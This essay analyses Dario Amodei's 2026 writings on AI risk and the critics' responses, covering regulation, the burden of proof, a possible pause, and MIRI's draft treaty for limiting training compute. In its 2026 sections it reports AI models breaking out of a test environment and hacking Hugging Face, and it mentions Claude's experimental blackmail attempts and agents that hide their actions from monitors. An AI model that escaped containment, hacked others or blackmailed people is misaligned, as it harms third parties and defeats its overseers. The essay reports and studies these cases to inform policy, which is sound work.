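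Mowshowitz calls Amodei's basic explanation of economic disruption solid, and says people can't do much more than buy a little time. If people stay alive and in control, he thinks redistribution could give everyone material abundance, though only explicit protectionism would save their jobs. He is more concerned about who will have influence. Amodei fears that a few people will become rich enough to control the government, while ordinary citizens lose the power that comes from being needed in the economy. Mowshowitz thinks citizens will lose this power however people divide the money. He would "worry less about wealth concentration among the humans" and more about AIs acquiring wealth and influence.

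Mowshowitz doesn't explain how the wealth would get from people to AIs. An AI that manages a fund faithfully makes the fund's owner richer, which is the problem Amodei describes. For the AI to gain power, it would have to pursue its own aims, or the owner would have to stop directing it. Owners could gradually stop directing their AIs if those who left every decision to AI earned more than those who didn't.

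The pessimists disagree about how likely this is. A LessWrong commenter puts the chance of extinction at 15–30% and thinks most other futures leave humanity permanently sidelined, perhaps with its property rights intact but only a tiny share of the world's resources. Greenblatt accepts that people could lose power without a misaligned takeover, but doesn't think this is likely enough to change how he describes the risk.

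Pessimists have said less about the indirect effects Amodei describes. Mowshowitz expects that, if people survive, AI will make human life unhealthy in dozens of ways and improve it in others. He scoffs at the idea that longer lives might make people unstable or power-seeking, and considers it more like science fiction than any claim prominent pessimists have made. But he misreads Amodei, who raises that worry about attempts to make people smarter, not about longer lives.

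### Whether these risks depend on solving misalignment

If a country of AI geniuses could take over the world, then until someone has made it safe, it may seem pointless to worry about who owns it or whom it puts out of work. Mowshowitz makes part of this argument when he says anyone who can control such an AI can take over too. A dictator who can't control it gains nothing lasting. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks Amodei why the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

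The objection is strongest for the seizure of power, which requires obedient and extremely capable AI. It is much weaker for terrorism and job losses, because AI that couldn't take over might still help a terrorist kill people or replace a junior analyst. Those harms could come first, and Mowshowitz himself wants defences against biological attacks now.

Near the end of the essay, Amodei says he considers all the risks because reducing one can make another worse. Building AI slowly enough to make it safe might let an autocracy get ahead. The tools that democracies need against autocracies could create tyranny at home, and an overreaction to bioterrorism could produce a surveillance state. Someone who thought only about misalignment would miss these tradeoffs.

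But whether democracies should put speed ahead of safety depends heavily on the size of the misalignment risk. Suppose they have a 90% chance of building powerful AI first if they race and a 60% chance if they are careful, and that an AI built carefully has a 90% chance of obeying them. Being careful then gives them a 54% chance of coming first with an AI they control. If a rushed AI has a 70% chance of obeying them, racing raises that to 63%. If it has only a 50% chance, racing lowers it to 45%, and they would do better to be careful even if they counted a Chinese victory as a total loss.

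## Targeted rules and the evidence needed for stronger ones

Amodei would begin with disclosure laws. He would add much stronger laws only on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", once people know enough about the danger to write a rule that addresses it. The pessimists doubt that such evidence will come in time, and Stewart thinks the companies should have to show that their technology is safe.

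### The case for starting small

One of Amodei's reasons for restraint is that laws coerce people who doubt the risks, and he thinks there is "some chance they are right". A law forces a developer who thinks AI is harmless to pay for precautions, but without it the developer exposes everyone else to whatever risk there is, including people who consider that risk intolerable. Since either choice overrides someone's judgement, the case for restraint has to rest on how likely each side is to be wrong and how bad the consequences of its mistake would be.

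Amodei has better reason to expect rules to backfire. Anthropic set rules for itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised. He says the company found "over and over again" that it had drawn lines that seemed important beforehand but silly afterwards. A legislature that made the same mistake would probably take longer to correct it. Meanwhile, companies might waste time on tests that made nobody safer, and safety laws in general would look foolish.

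Amodei makes an exception for chips. He cites export controls as a great example of a judicious rule because they are simple and "appear to mostly just work", even though they cost American chipmakers sales, bind companies that object to them, and rest partly on a forecast of what China would do with powerful AI. He therefore seems to use "surgical" to mean well aimed and easy to apply, not necessarily mild. A strict limit on the most dangerous kind of training might qualify too, if someone could define it as clearly as a ban on selling chips.

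Mowshowitz thinks it is almost always wise to intervene surgically, "provided you still do enough to get the job done", and he agrees that very costly measures need better evidence and more consensus. But he is bothered by how Anthropic has used this principle.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

His example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued those that didn't. In July, Anthropic asked legislators for large changes, so that the state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing the rules before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic wrote in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company wasn't certain. Governor Gavin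 Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Mowshowitz calls SB 1047 "remarkably surgical" and says Anthropic used arguments about precision to attack it. That fairly describes the July letter but leaves out the August one. Anthropic's original request is weak against the largest risks because it relies on the threat of lawsuits. That threat makes a company careful about harms it expects to survive and pay for, but nobody can sue after an AI takeover.

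Anthropic later supported two narrower laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to Amodei, neither law applies to companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and both let developers withhold the technical details of how to make a biological weapon.

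These laws do little of the damage that Amodei fears from regulation. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, relays a report that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August. At that rate, the company takes in the maximum fine for one violation in about eight minutes.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares state and international rules in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those that matched what the industry was already doing passed. This supports Amodei's view of what legislators would accept. It also suggests that the new laws will mostly affect companies that had been less open than their rivals, and may reveal little about those that already published their tests.

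Mowshowitz considers transparency laws a fine place to start but asks where Anthropic would go next. He says the company was "deeply reluctant even with extremely modest proposals" and expects this to continue.

### Who has to prove what

In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Stewart objects that Amodei's demand for evidence reverses what Anthropic used to say, telling him, "You flipped the burden of proof." Stewart thinks a company whose research might destroy the world should have to show that it won't, but he says the AI industry asks for definitive proof of danger before it changes course. He exaggerates Amodei's standard for new laws, because Amodei asks for stronger evidence, not definitive proof.

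The earlier statement comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes three situations the world might be in. In the optimistic situation, existing techniques are largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build such a system. Anthropic warned that the signs of a pessimistic or nearly pessimistic situation "may be sudden and hard to spot". It concluded that it should always act as though it might be in such a situation, "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not".

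Stewart's two quotations don't contradict each other. Anthropic committed to assuming that it *might* be in a pessimistic situation, which is weaker than assuming that it is, and a company can take that possibility seriously while it continues to build AI. That commitment also concerns Anthropic's own conduct, whereas the passage from January concerns laws that bind everyone. Amodei draws this distinction himself when he says that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept "quite significant costs", but that regulation imposes costs on other people, many of whom don't believe in the risk.

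The reasoning from 2023 is harder to limit to one company. If the signs come suddenly, they will surprise legislators at least as much as Anthropic, which sees its models first. Anthropic also warned that the worst situations might look like the best ones until someone had built very powerful AI. It had governments in mind as well as itself. In a pessimistic situation, it would "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a nearly pessimistic one, the right response might include halting AI progress while researchers worked on safety. A government that waits for imminent, concrete danger is poorly prepared for the situation Anthropic described.

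When readers asked how likely Anthropic thought each situation was, an employee declined to give an official figure, but thought staff views averaged out to something like an even spread, because no real evidence yet favoured any of the possibilities. Taken literally, that leaves a substantial chance of a pessimistic situation. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic who held Anthropic to this document before Stewart did, complaining that its leaders had since become very optimistic about controlling AI.

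### When it is safe to wait

A government can safely wait for evidence if a clear warning will come before any irreversible harm and leave enough time to act. How sure it needs to be of that depends on how likely the danger is.

Suppose that strong rules cost 1 unit and a catastrophe costs 100. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, and *q* the chance that, if it is real, a warning comes in time. A government that acts now pays 1 in every case, assuming that its rules work. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger isn't real. If the danger is real, it pays 1 for later rules when the warning comes in time and 100 when it doesn't. Its expected cost is

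*p*[*q* + 100(1 − *q*)].

If *p* is 5%, which is Greenblatt's guess at Amodei's view, waiting is better only when *q* is above about 81%. If *p* is 40%, Greenblatt's own estimate, *q* has to be above 98%. If *p* is 1%, waiting is never the worse choice.

Amodei would say that early rules often don't work, because nobody knows yet what they should target. If early rules prevented the catastrophe only half the time, and the government could never improve them, waiting would become much more attractive. But if a warning allowed the government to correct its early rules at no extra cost, most of this added advantage of waiting would disappear.

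| Chance that the danger is real | Early rules always work | Early rules work half the time, with no correction | Early rules work half the time, but a warning lets the government fix them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 30% | 61% |
| 40% | 98% | 48% | 97% |

*The chance of a timely warning above which waiting is cheaper.*

The figures for harm are invented, and anyone who counts extinction as more than 100 times worse than strict regulation will need an even more reliable warning. Still, Amodei's best argument for waiting, that early rules would be badly aimed, depends heavily on governments being unable to correct them.

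*How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) gives the fullest defence of the evidence-led approach. Kevin Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, and his article appeared on the legal site Lawfare on the day Amodei published the essay. He says legislators are rushing ahead with rules backed by little or no evidence. For example, legislators in Utah and Washington want AI companion apps to remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are using AI. Frazier points out that nobody knows whether the reminders work, and that they might teach people to ignore important notices. He wants laws to fund research into their own effects and to expire unless legislators renew them.

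Frazier is right that laws should produce evidence of whether they work. But an expiry date makes it easier to correct a mistake, so it also strengthens the case for acting early. His example of hourly reminders also involves a small, reversible harm, since a state can repeal them the following year if they fail. Frazier would reserve intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". That standard is stricter than anything Amodei asks for, and no government could meet it for human extinction before it was too late. Frazier also warns that exempting small companies doesn't settle the question of cost, since startups dispute that the revenue limits spare them the burden.

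Stewart is suspicious of calls to wait for more data. He reminded Shapira that tobacco companies publicly stressed scientific uncertainty to delay action, while knowing more about lung cancer than they admitted. He called this comparison the most cynical interpretation of Amodei's position, and said Amodei might instead be reasoning in good faith towards the conclusion that suits his business. Shapira suggested, more kindly, that Amodei isn't convinced and that evidence would convince him.

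Unlike the tobacco executives, Amodei runs a company that publishes embarrassing results, such as Claude's attempts at blackmail, and he says that an honest search for evidence must also be able to find a lack of danger. The comparison fits better on incentives, because a company that profits from delay can keep saying the evidence isn't quite strong enough as long as nobody has agreed on what would be enough.

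One remedy is to decide in advance which test results or incidents would trigger stricter rules. Anthropic did something similar for itself in 2023, when it committed not to develop models beyond a certain level of ability unless it could meet safety standards. Amodei's experience with thresholds that later looked silly is a reason against writing such triggers into law. But if a trigger started an independent review instead of an automatic ban, a badly chosen threshold would do much less harm.

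### Evidence that moves politicians

Greenblatt thinks Amodei confuses the evidence needed to persuade politicians to act without much of a backlash with the evidence that should persuade a reasonable government. Greenblatt guesses that Amodei privately thinks very strong action would already be justified if the political will existed, perhaps after more evidence of what AI can do but without any more evidence that it is dangerous. If so, the January essay presents a judgement about politics as a judgement about risk, and readers who trust Amodei will conclude that the danger doesn't yet justify much action.

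Amodei partly confirmed this guess in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalls that it was hard to persuade most policymakers and companies to do anything but leave AI alone. Transparency laws, chip controls and data on jobs were not enough, he writes, but "have felt like all that was possible". He also gives a non-political reason: in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. His caution therefore came from both political constraints and uncertainty about the risks, and the January essay had put much more weight on the uncertainty.

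The June essay also makes his timetable look difficult. Amodei says Congress can take several years to act, while another year or two of current trends would probably produce powerful AI. If a warning in mid-2026 led to a federal law three years later, the law would arrive at least a year after the systems it was meant to control. He worries that governments' first steps are already at least a year behind the technology. In January, Mowshowitz had complained that Amodei didn't mention building the capacity to slow down or intervene if needed. A strategy of waiting depends on that capacity, because the government must be able to respond when a warning comes.

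### Whether 2026 supplied the evidence

By June, less than five months after the first essay, Amodei was calling for binding regulation because, he wrote, "now the risks are clearly here." His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking showed that frontier AI could threaten banks, critical infrastructure and national security.

He compares AI at this stage with aeroplanes, which the US government can ground if they're unsafe. Anthropic's proposal would require independent experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Governments could block a model that posed unacceptable risks or reverse its release. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

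According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover models that took more than 10²⁵ mathematical operations to train, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Anthropic (2026) admits in its framework that it is more confident about some parts than others. Rozen (2026) reports in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* that Anthropic also opposed any move by Congress to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law to replace them.

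This partly answers Mowshowitz's doubt about the next step. Anthropic proposed that step within months, and its plan would give governments more power than its main rival's would. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts the plan with one OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which an outside evaluator couldn't stop a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that Amodei also wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory. Proposing a law is still easier than supporting a particular bill through amendments and lobbying, which is where Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic fell short over SB 1047.

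The evidence that changed Amodei's mind was mostly about what AI can do. Mythos Preview showed that AI could do great damage if someone used it to attack computers, not that it would attack anyone on its own initiative. Amodei says only that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind". Yet his proposal would let governments block a model because people might lose control of it. He was now willing to support strong rules against that danger before seeing the concrete evidence he had asked for in January, which is close to what Greenblatt guessed he would accept.

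More direct evidence about loss of control came in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer. It also began monitoring its models' reasoning and actions more closely, and testing them in environments that made it harder for them to reach the internet. OpenAI said these controls were also a response to an unreleased model, Astra, which had no part in the attack but posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own rules.

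Most earlier examples of AI misbehaviour came from experiments with fictional victims, which sceptics could dismiss as artificial. The attack on Hugging Face harmed a real company that had no part in the test. It is the kind of concrete evidence Amodei had said was missing, and it is specific enough to help people write rules about how companies isolate and monitor their agents.

The attack is weaker evidence for the full pessimistic argument. The models were being tested on their hacking skills, which gave them a reason to hack. METR investigated the attack in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. They crossed a boundary because doing so might help with a task, as instrumental convergence predicts, but they didn't try to gain lasting power over people. A pessimist would reply that more capable agents with longer tasks would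 have more to gain from power, and that OpenAI had failed to contain even these agents.

The incident is also a small piece of evidence about warnings. This one came before any irreversible harm, and OpenAI responded within weeks, which is how Amodei's approach is supposed to work. But agents that were better at hiding might have given no warning, and no law required the pause that Kahn describes, which was OpenAI's own decision.

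The attack did not settle the political argument either. Kahn reports that in August David Sacks, who was no longer Trump's AI tsar, criticized the idea of any agency for AI as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Sacks said models would wait in long queues for approval while China faced no such limits, and he accused Amodei of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei answered that he tried to design rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones. Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

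Sacks complained a month after AI agents had attacked a real company, and the proposal he opposed exempted small developers and covered only four dangers. Amodei blames such opposition on extreme proposals, but he met it even with a carefully drafted one. He says even stricter measures may be necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes. A legislator can't tell from that analogy which test result or incident should trigger the change, and people who weren't persuaded in August could take a long time to accept one.

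## Whether a pause is possible

The law Amodei proposed in June would let companies keep building more powerful AI as long as each model passed its tests. Many pessimists want governments to halt that work, or slow it greatly, until someone knows how to make superintelligence safe. In the January essay, Amodei calls this idea "fundamentally untenable".

### Why he thinks nobody could stop

He makes the argument in a single paragraph, which has five steps.

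1. The recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough raw computation. Its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor.
2. If one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
3. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going.
4. AI has enormous economic and military value, so those countries have strong reasons to continue.
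5. Nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement, so he can't see how anyone could convince them to stop.

The pessimists accept much of this. Even MIRI's technical governance team, which has drafted a treaty against superintelligence, doesn't think one country can solve the problem by stopping alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone could enforce an agreement.

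Shapira grants that AI, like fire, would be discovered eventually, but says "eventually" could mean a hundred years. He wants progress on alignment to finish ahead of progress on capabilities, and thinks taking ten or twenty years instead of two could make that possible.

Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, holds a similar view. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's July proposal, *AI 2040*, accepts that people can't prevent superintelligence but aims to delay it until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Kokotajlo described his earlier *AI 2027* to Lawfare as a scenario forecast, whereas *AI 2040* sets out what he and his co-authors want to happen. They could agree with Amodei's first step and still ask for a delay until 2040.

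### The lead he would spend

Amodei sees a way to "a slight moderation" in AI development. The export controls he wants would delay autocracies for a few years at most, until they could make their own chips. Democracies could use some of that lead to build powerful AI more carefully and still beat the autocracies comfortably. Industry standards and regulation would manage the race between companies within democracies.

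Mowshowitz thought this was a dismal offer from the executive he regards as the responsible one. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, made a related objection to Amodei's June essay, arguing that governments have to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. The attack on Hugging Face supports his argument, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, and a power to block releases wouldn't have stopped them.

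The plan also needs a lead large enough to leave time for extra care. If the United States is six months ahead, as Scher and colleagues estimate, and wants to finish three months ahead, it has only three months for it. Amodei is counting on export controls to widen the gap. The model theft that Greenblatt worries about could close it again, but he adds that the United States could steal models from autocracies too. If so, it might not have to push AI forward at all to keep up.

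Greenblatt suggests that democracies that have more computing power than their rivals could use only as much as those rivals do to make AI more capable, and use the rest for safety. With ten times as many chips as a rival, they could give 90% of them to safety research, which would also slow AI progress.

He worries that the slowdown would come when progress was already extremely fast. The table shows how much time a cut in computing power would add to an advance that takes a year at today's pace, if research slows in proportion to the cut.

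| Pace of research before the cut | Time gained by a fivefold cut | Time gained by a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 4 years | 9 years |
| 10 times as fast | about 5 months | about 11 months |
| 50 times as fast | about 1 month | about 2 months |

The assumption is generous, because some research depends more on ideas than on computing power and would slow down less. But AI would presumably be speeding up safety research too, so a month of it might achieve as much as many months do now. Greenblatt concludes that a lead in computing power probably does allow a moderate slowdown. Amodei claims something similar, but Greenblatt thinks a much larger slowdown, by agreement with China, would also be feasible.

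### Chips as the bottleneck

Stewart's main reply to Amodei is that "raw computation" requires chips that are extremely difficult to manufacture. He told Shapira that if the main ingredient of AI were water, or something else abundant and easy to make, Amodei would be right that nobody could stop it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, and that TSMC makes them with machines that only ASML produces. Inspectors would have far fewer places to watch than if they had to follow every programmer.

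Amodei's own plan depends on the same bottleneck, since export controls would achieve nothing if autocracies could easily make the chips themselves. He could reply that refusing to sell something is much easier than persuading a rival to accept inspectors, and that the bottleneck won't last. But China's progress in making chips is a bigger problem for export controls than for a treaty China has signed, because the treaty would put Chinese chip factories under inspection as well.

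### What the draft treaty would do

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. All members would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory work towards it. An international technical body would inspect facilities and update the rules, under an executive council that would at first include only those two countries.

The main limits apply to the number of mathematical operations used to train a model.

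| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers must report the run and get approval, and inspectors monitor it and can pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Developers also couldn't use more than 10²³ operations on post-training. These limits would set AI development back, not just freeze it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the training limit. Anthropic's June proposal would only regulate models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The treaty would still let people use existing AI, and it would permit narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

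To enforce the limits, countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and might achieve half of that in practice. For a cluster just small enough to stay outside the monitored facilities, reaching the prohibited level would take

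10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years. It would reach the 10²² level, above which it needed approval, in about two weeks. But if 100 such clusters could work together without losing efficiency, they would reach the prohibited level in two weeks too. This is one reason why the treaty also restricts research into distributed training, along with research into better AI chips and much more efficient algorithms.

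Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips by comparing sales records with owners' reports, checking for unusual electricity use, and relying on whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to check how they were being used. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of this checking. Banned research is harder to detect, since a few people can do it without a large building. Scher and colleagues propose interviews and whistleblower protection. For researchers whose jobs the treaty would end, MIRI cites the precedent of a centre that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work.

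If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

Many of these methods come from arms control. The inspections are modeled on the treaty on chemical weapons, and the plan to gather chips in known places draws on a nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow. These precedents weaken Amodei's claim that no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists, because they show that rivals sometimes accept intrusive inspections, but they leave open whether the same inspections would work on software.

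### Cheating, secret projects and better algorithms

A country could sign the treaty and hide some chips, or run forbidden experiments in a monitored facility and describe them as ordinary work. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. He was also unsure whether some of the verification methods were feasible.

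The leading countries, China and the United States, would be especially hard to restrain. According to MIRI's summary, the treaty's executive council works by unanimous consent and approves surprise inspections, which seems to let either country block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and threaten to leave the treaty or attack. Attacking a datacentre in a small country might end a secret project, but attacking one in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. MIRI hopes the treaty would prevent such conflicts by giving countries other ways to check on each other.

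A country could also obey the treaty for years and then expel the inspectors. It would still have its chips, already gathered into a few large facilities. Greenblatt's suggestion that each side destroy a large fraction of its computing power deals with this problem better than monitoring does, because a country that left the treaty couldn't recover the destroyed chips. If both sides destroyed 80%, a country with a tenfold advantage would keep it, so the United States wouldn't have to give up its lead. Each side would still have to know roughly how many chips the other started with. Greenblatt thinks this deal would be very easy to enforce, and that the most useful agreements would be harder than the easiest arms control treaties but still doable.

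Better algorithms may be a greater threat to a long pause than hidden chips, because they let developers build the same AI with less computing power. A LessWrong commenter worked out what would happen if governments froze the size of the largest training runs but did nothing about algorithms. The calculation uses estimates from Epoch AI that training runs grow four- to fivefold each year, and that better algorithms make computing power about three times as effective. If both trends contribute to progress, freezing the first multiplies the time until dangerous AI by

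(ln 4.5 + ln 3) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.4.

With a freeze, dangerous AI that was five years away would be about 12 years away, a delay of seven years. The commenter doubts that algorithms can keep improving at this rate indefinitely, and if they can't, the delay would be longer. But if AI researchers tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, dangerous AI would arrive in about 2.7 years without a freeze and 3.9 years with one, a delay of little more than a year.

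The draft treaty would also restrict research to avoid this. Scher and colleagues want the agreement in place before AI can automate AI research, and they say further advances could make the agreement less effective. They wrote this in 2025, and by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research. If a treaty left existing models in use, anyone willing to break the rules would still have a capable research assistant.

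Another commenter on LessWrong, broadly sympathetic to a slowdown, doesn't expect one that started now to stay stable for more than five to ten years, because people could disguise AI systems by spreading them over many computers. The first commenter answered that disguising a finished model as it runs is easier than disguising the training of one, and that chip factories are even harder to hide. Even a five-year slowdown would be much more than the moderation Amodei expects if the American lead stays near six months.

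The treaty would have drawbacks even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. They also say it would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though fewer than the world faces on its present course. Amodei might dispute that comparison, since he fears governments that use technology to control people, and the treaty would require governments to watch computers and researchers. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 2% could reasonably reject the treaty, but at Greenblatt's 40%, it might be worth the drawbacks even if it worked only half the time.

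### Whether calling it impossible makes it so

Stewart told Shapira that Amodei's pessimism about coordination could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because governments that think cooperation is impossible will always choose to race. Amodei had made the same charge against people who believe in doom. He also distrusts neat theories about AI, yet he is very sure that nobody could negotiate a slowdown. A LessWrong commenter used that distrust against him, asking why a slowdown should be any easier to predict than misalignment.

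Whether Stewart is right depends on what each country thinks it would gain by racing alone. Suppose both countries value a mutual pause at 10 and a mutual race at 4, and a country that pauses while the other races gets 0. If racing alone is worth 7, a country should pause if it thinks the other is more than 57% likely to pause. Telling everyone that cooperation is impossible could then prevent it. If racing alone is worth 12, a country does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do, and saying that cooperation is possible makes no difference. Inspections could still help by making it harder to race alone undetected.

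A country that believes superintelligence would probably escape its control has little to gain by building it first. Amodei thinks developers have a good chance of controlling it, so he sees it as too valuable for rivals to give up. The pessimists think that value is mostly illusory and that governments might cooperate once they understood this, but the pessimists would have to convince Beijing as well as Washington.

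Stewart contrasts Amodei with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In Stewart's paraphrase, Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that a pause would be very difficult but good if someone could make it work. Stewart doesn't expect a treaty to succeed, but thinks it is worth attempting and wishes Amodei would say so. Amodei may hold a similar view. Shapira recalls him saying that he would slow down if he could cooperate with Hassabis and the others, and a LessWrong commenter says that at Davos Amodei gave competition with China as his reason for not slowing down. In the January essay, Amodei describes this obstacle but doesn't say that he would like to slow down.

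Shapira and Stewart also object that Amodei judges a pause without comparing it with the alternative. Shapira says that slowing down and building superintelligence now are both terrible options. A plan with a 10% chance of success can still be the best one available. Greenblatt doesn't currently expect enough political will for a deal, but thinks a reasonable American government would push hard for one.

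### Pauses and talks in 2026

In July 2026, employees in the AI industry published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, two months before Amodei's similarly named essay. The letter is evidence that concern about the speed of AI development had spread beyond the pessimists. But employees can't commit their companies to a pause, and a company that paused couldn't make its competitors do the same.

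OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face is a better test of a pause by one company. OpenAI halted part of its training without a law requiring it or a promise from its rivals to do the same. The pause was short, though, and was meant to improve safeguards, not to wait until someone had solved alignment. Anthropic completed the three training runs that METR counted during a period that includes OpenAI's pause, which fits Amodei's claim that when one company stops, others carry on.

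Outsiders also could do little to check the pause. OpenAI decided what to stop, when to restart and what to disclose. An enforceable pause would need someone outside the company to confirm that the chips weren't training a model. That verification is the hardest part of the MIRI treaty, and a voluntary pause doesn't test it.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, which is modest evidence against the idea that autocracies would ignore any request to slow down. MIRI imagines governments adopting its treaty in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, while each started to track its own chips. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test inspection methods together only after those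 steps.

The dialogue could lead to these steps, but an agreement to talk doesn't limit anyone's training or let inspectors into a datacentre. Advance notice of training runs would be a more informative test, because each country could compare what the other declared with what its own intelligence agencies saw. Honest declarations would make a verified slowdown look more realistic than Amodei allowed in January, but if either side hid a large run, he would have good evidence for his view.

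## Whether Amodei's position changed between 2024 and 2026

In January 2026 Amodei thought it was untenable to slow AI substantially, and by September he was asking the whole industry to slow down. Whether he changed his mind depends on whether one compares his subject, his tone, his beliefs about the danger, or what he was willing to do about it. A writer who turns from benefits to risks may still believe the same things. The dispute is mainly about what he was willing to do, especially about the speed of AI development.

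| Date | Amodei's or Anthropic's position on the speed of AI |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Democracies should scale up quickly to gain a lead |
| January 2026 | They could spend part of their lead on "a slight moderation" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stops promising to pause without adequate safeguards if it has no significant lead |
| June 2026 | Governments should be able to block unsafe models |
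| September 2026 | Companies, and if possible states, should agree to slow down |
| November 2026 | The law should make companies wait before using a new model to build its successors |

### From *Machines of Loving Grace* to the January essay

Amodei's 2024 and 2026 essays have different subjects. In October 2024 he described a world in which everything had gone right, and he left misalignment almost entirely out of it. He wrote that an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". In January 2026 he put hostile AI first on his list of dangers. The added attention to risk is weak evidence that he had become more frightened, because he had said in 2024 that he already spent much of his time on the risks and was setting them aside for one essay.

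Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI word for word, including the remark that it would probably resemble "today's LLMs", although the models had changed greatly between 2024 and 2026. He was therefore worried about the same kind of system throughout.

Amodei's timeline changed more than it appears to. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026 he cited the earlier essay for the claim that it could be one to two years away, which meant 2027 or early 2028, so the earliest date had moved back by about as much time as had passed. The 2024 prediction hadn't failed, since "could" gave only an earliest date. His wording also became firmer. In January he gave the one-to-two-year date "a decent chance", and in June he called powerful AI likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. Mowshowitz noticed the careful "could", but worried that Amodei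 had been less careful elsewhere in the previous two weeks, and that people would remember a stupid prediction if 2027 ended without powerful AI.

Amodei's beliefs changed most clearly on AI that builds better AI. In a 2024 footnote, he said this would probably happen but would matter less than readers might imagine, because intelligence brings diminishing returns when other things limit progress. He was writing about science outside AI, so he didn't contradict himself when he said in January 2026 that AI was already speeding up AI research. Still, he had gone from playing down the feedback loop to using it as a reason to expect powerful AI soon, and by September it was one of his two reasons for slowing down.

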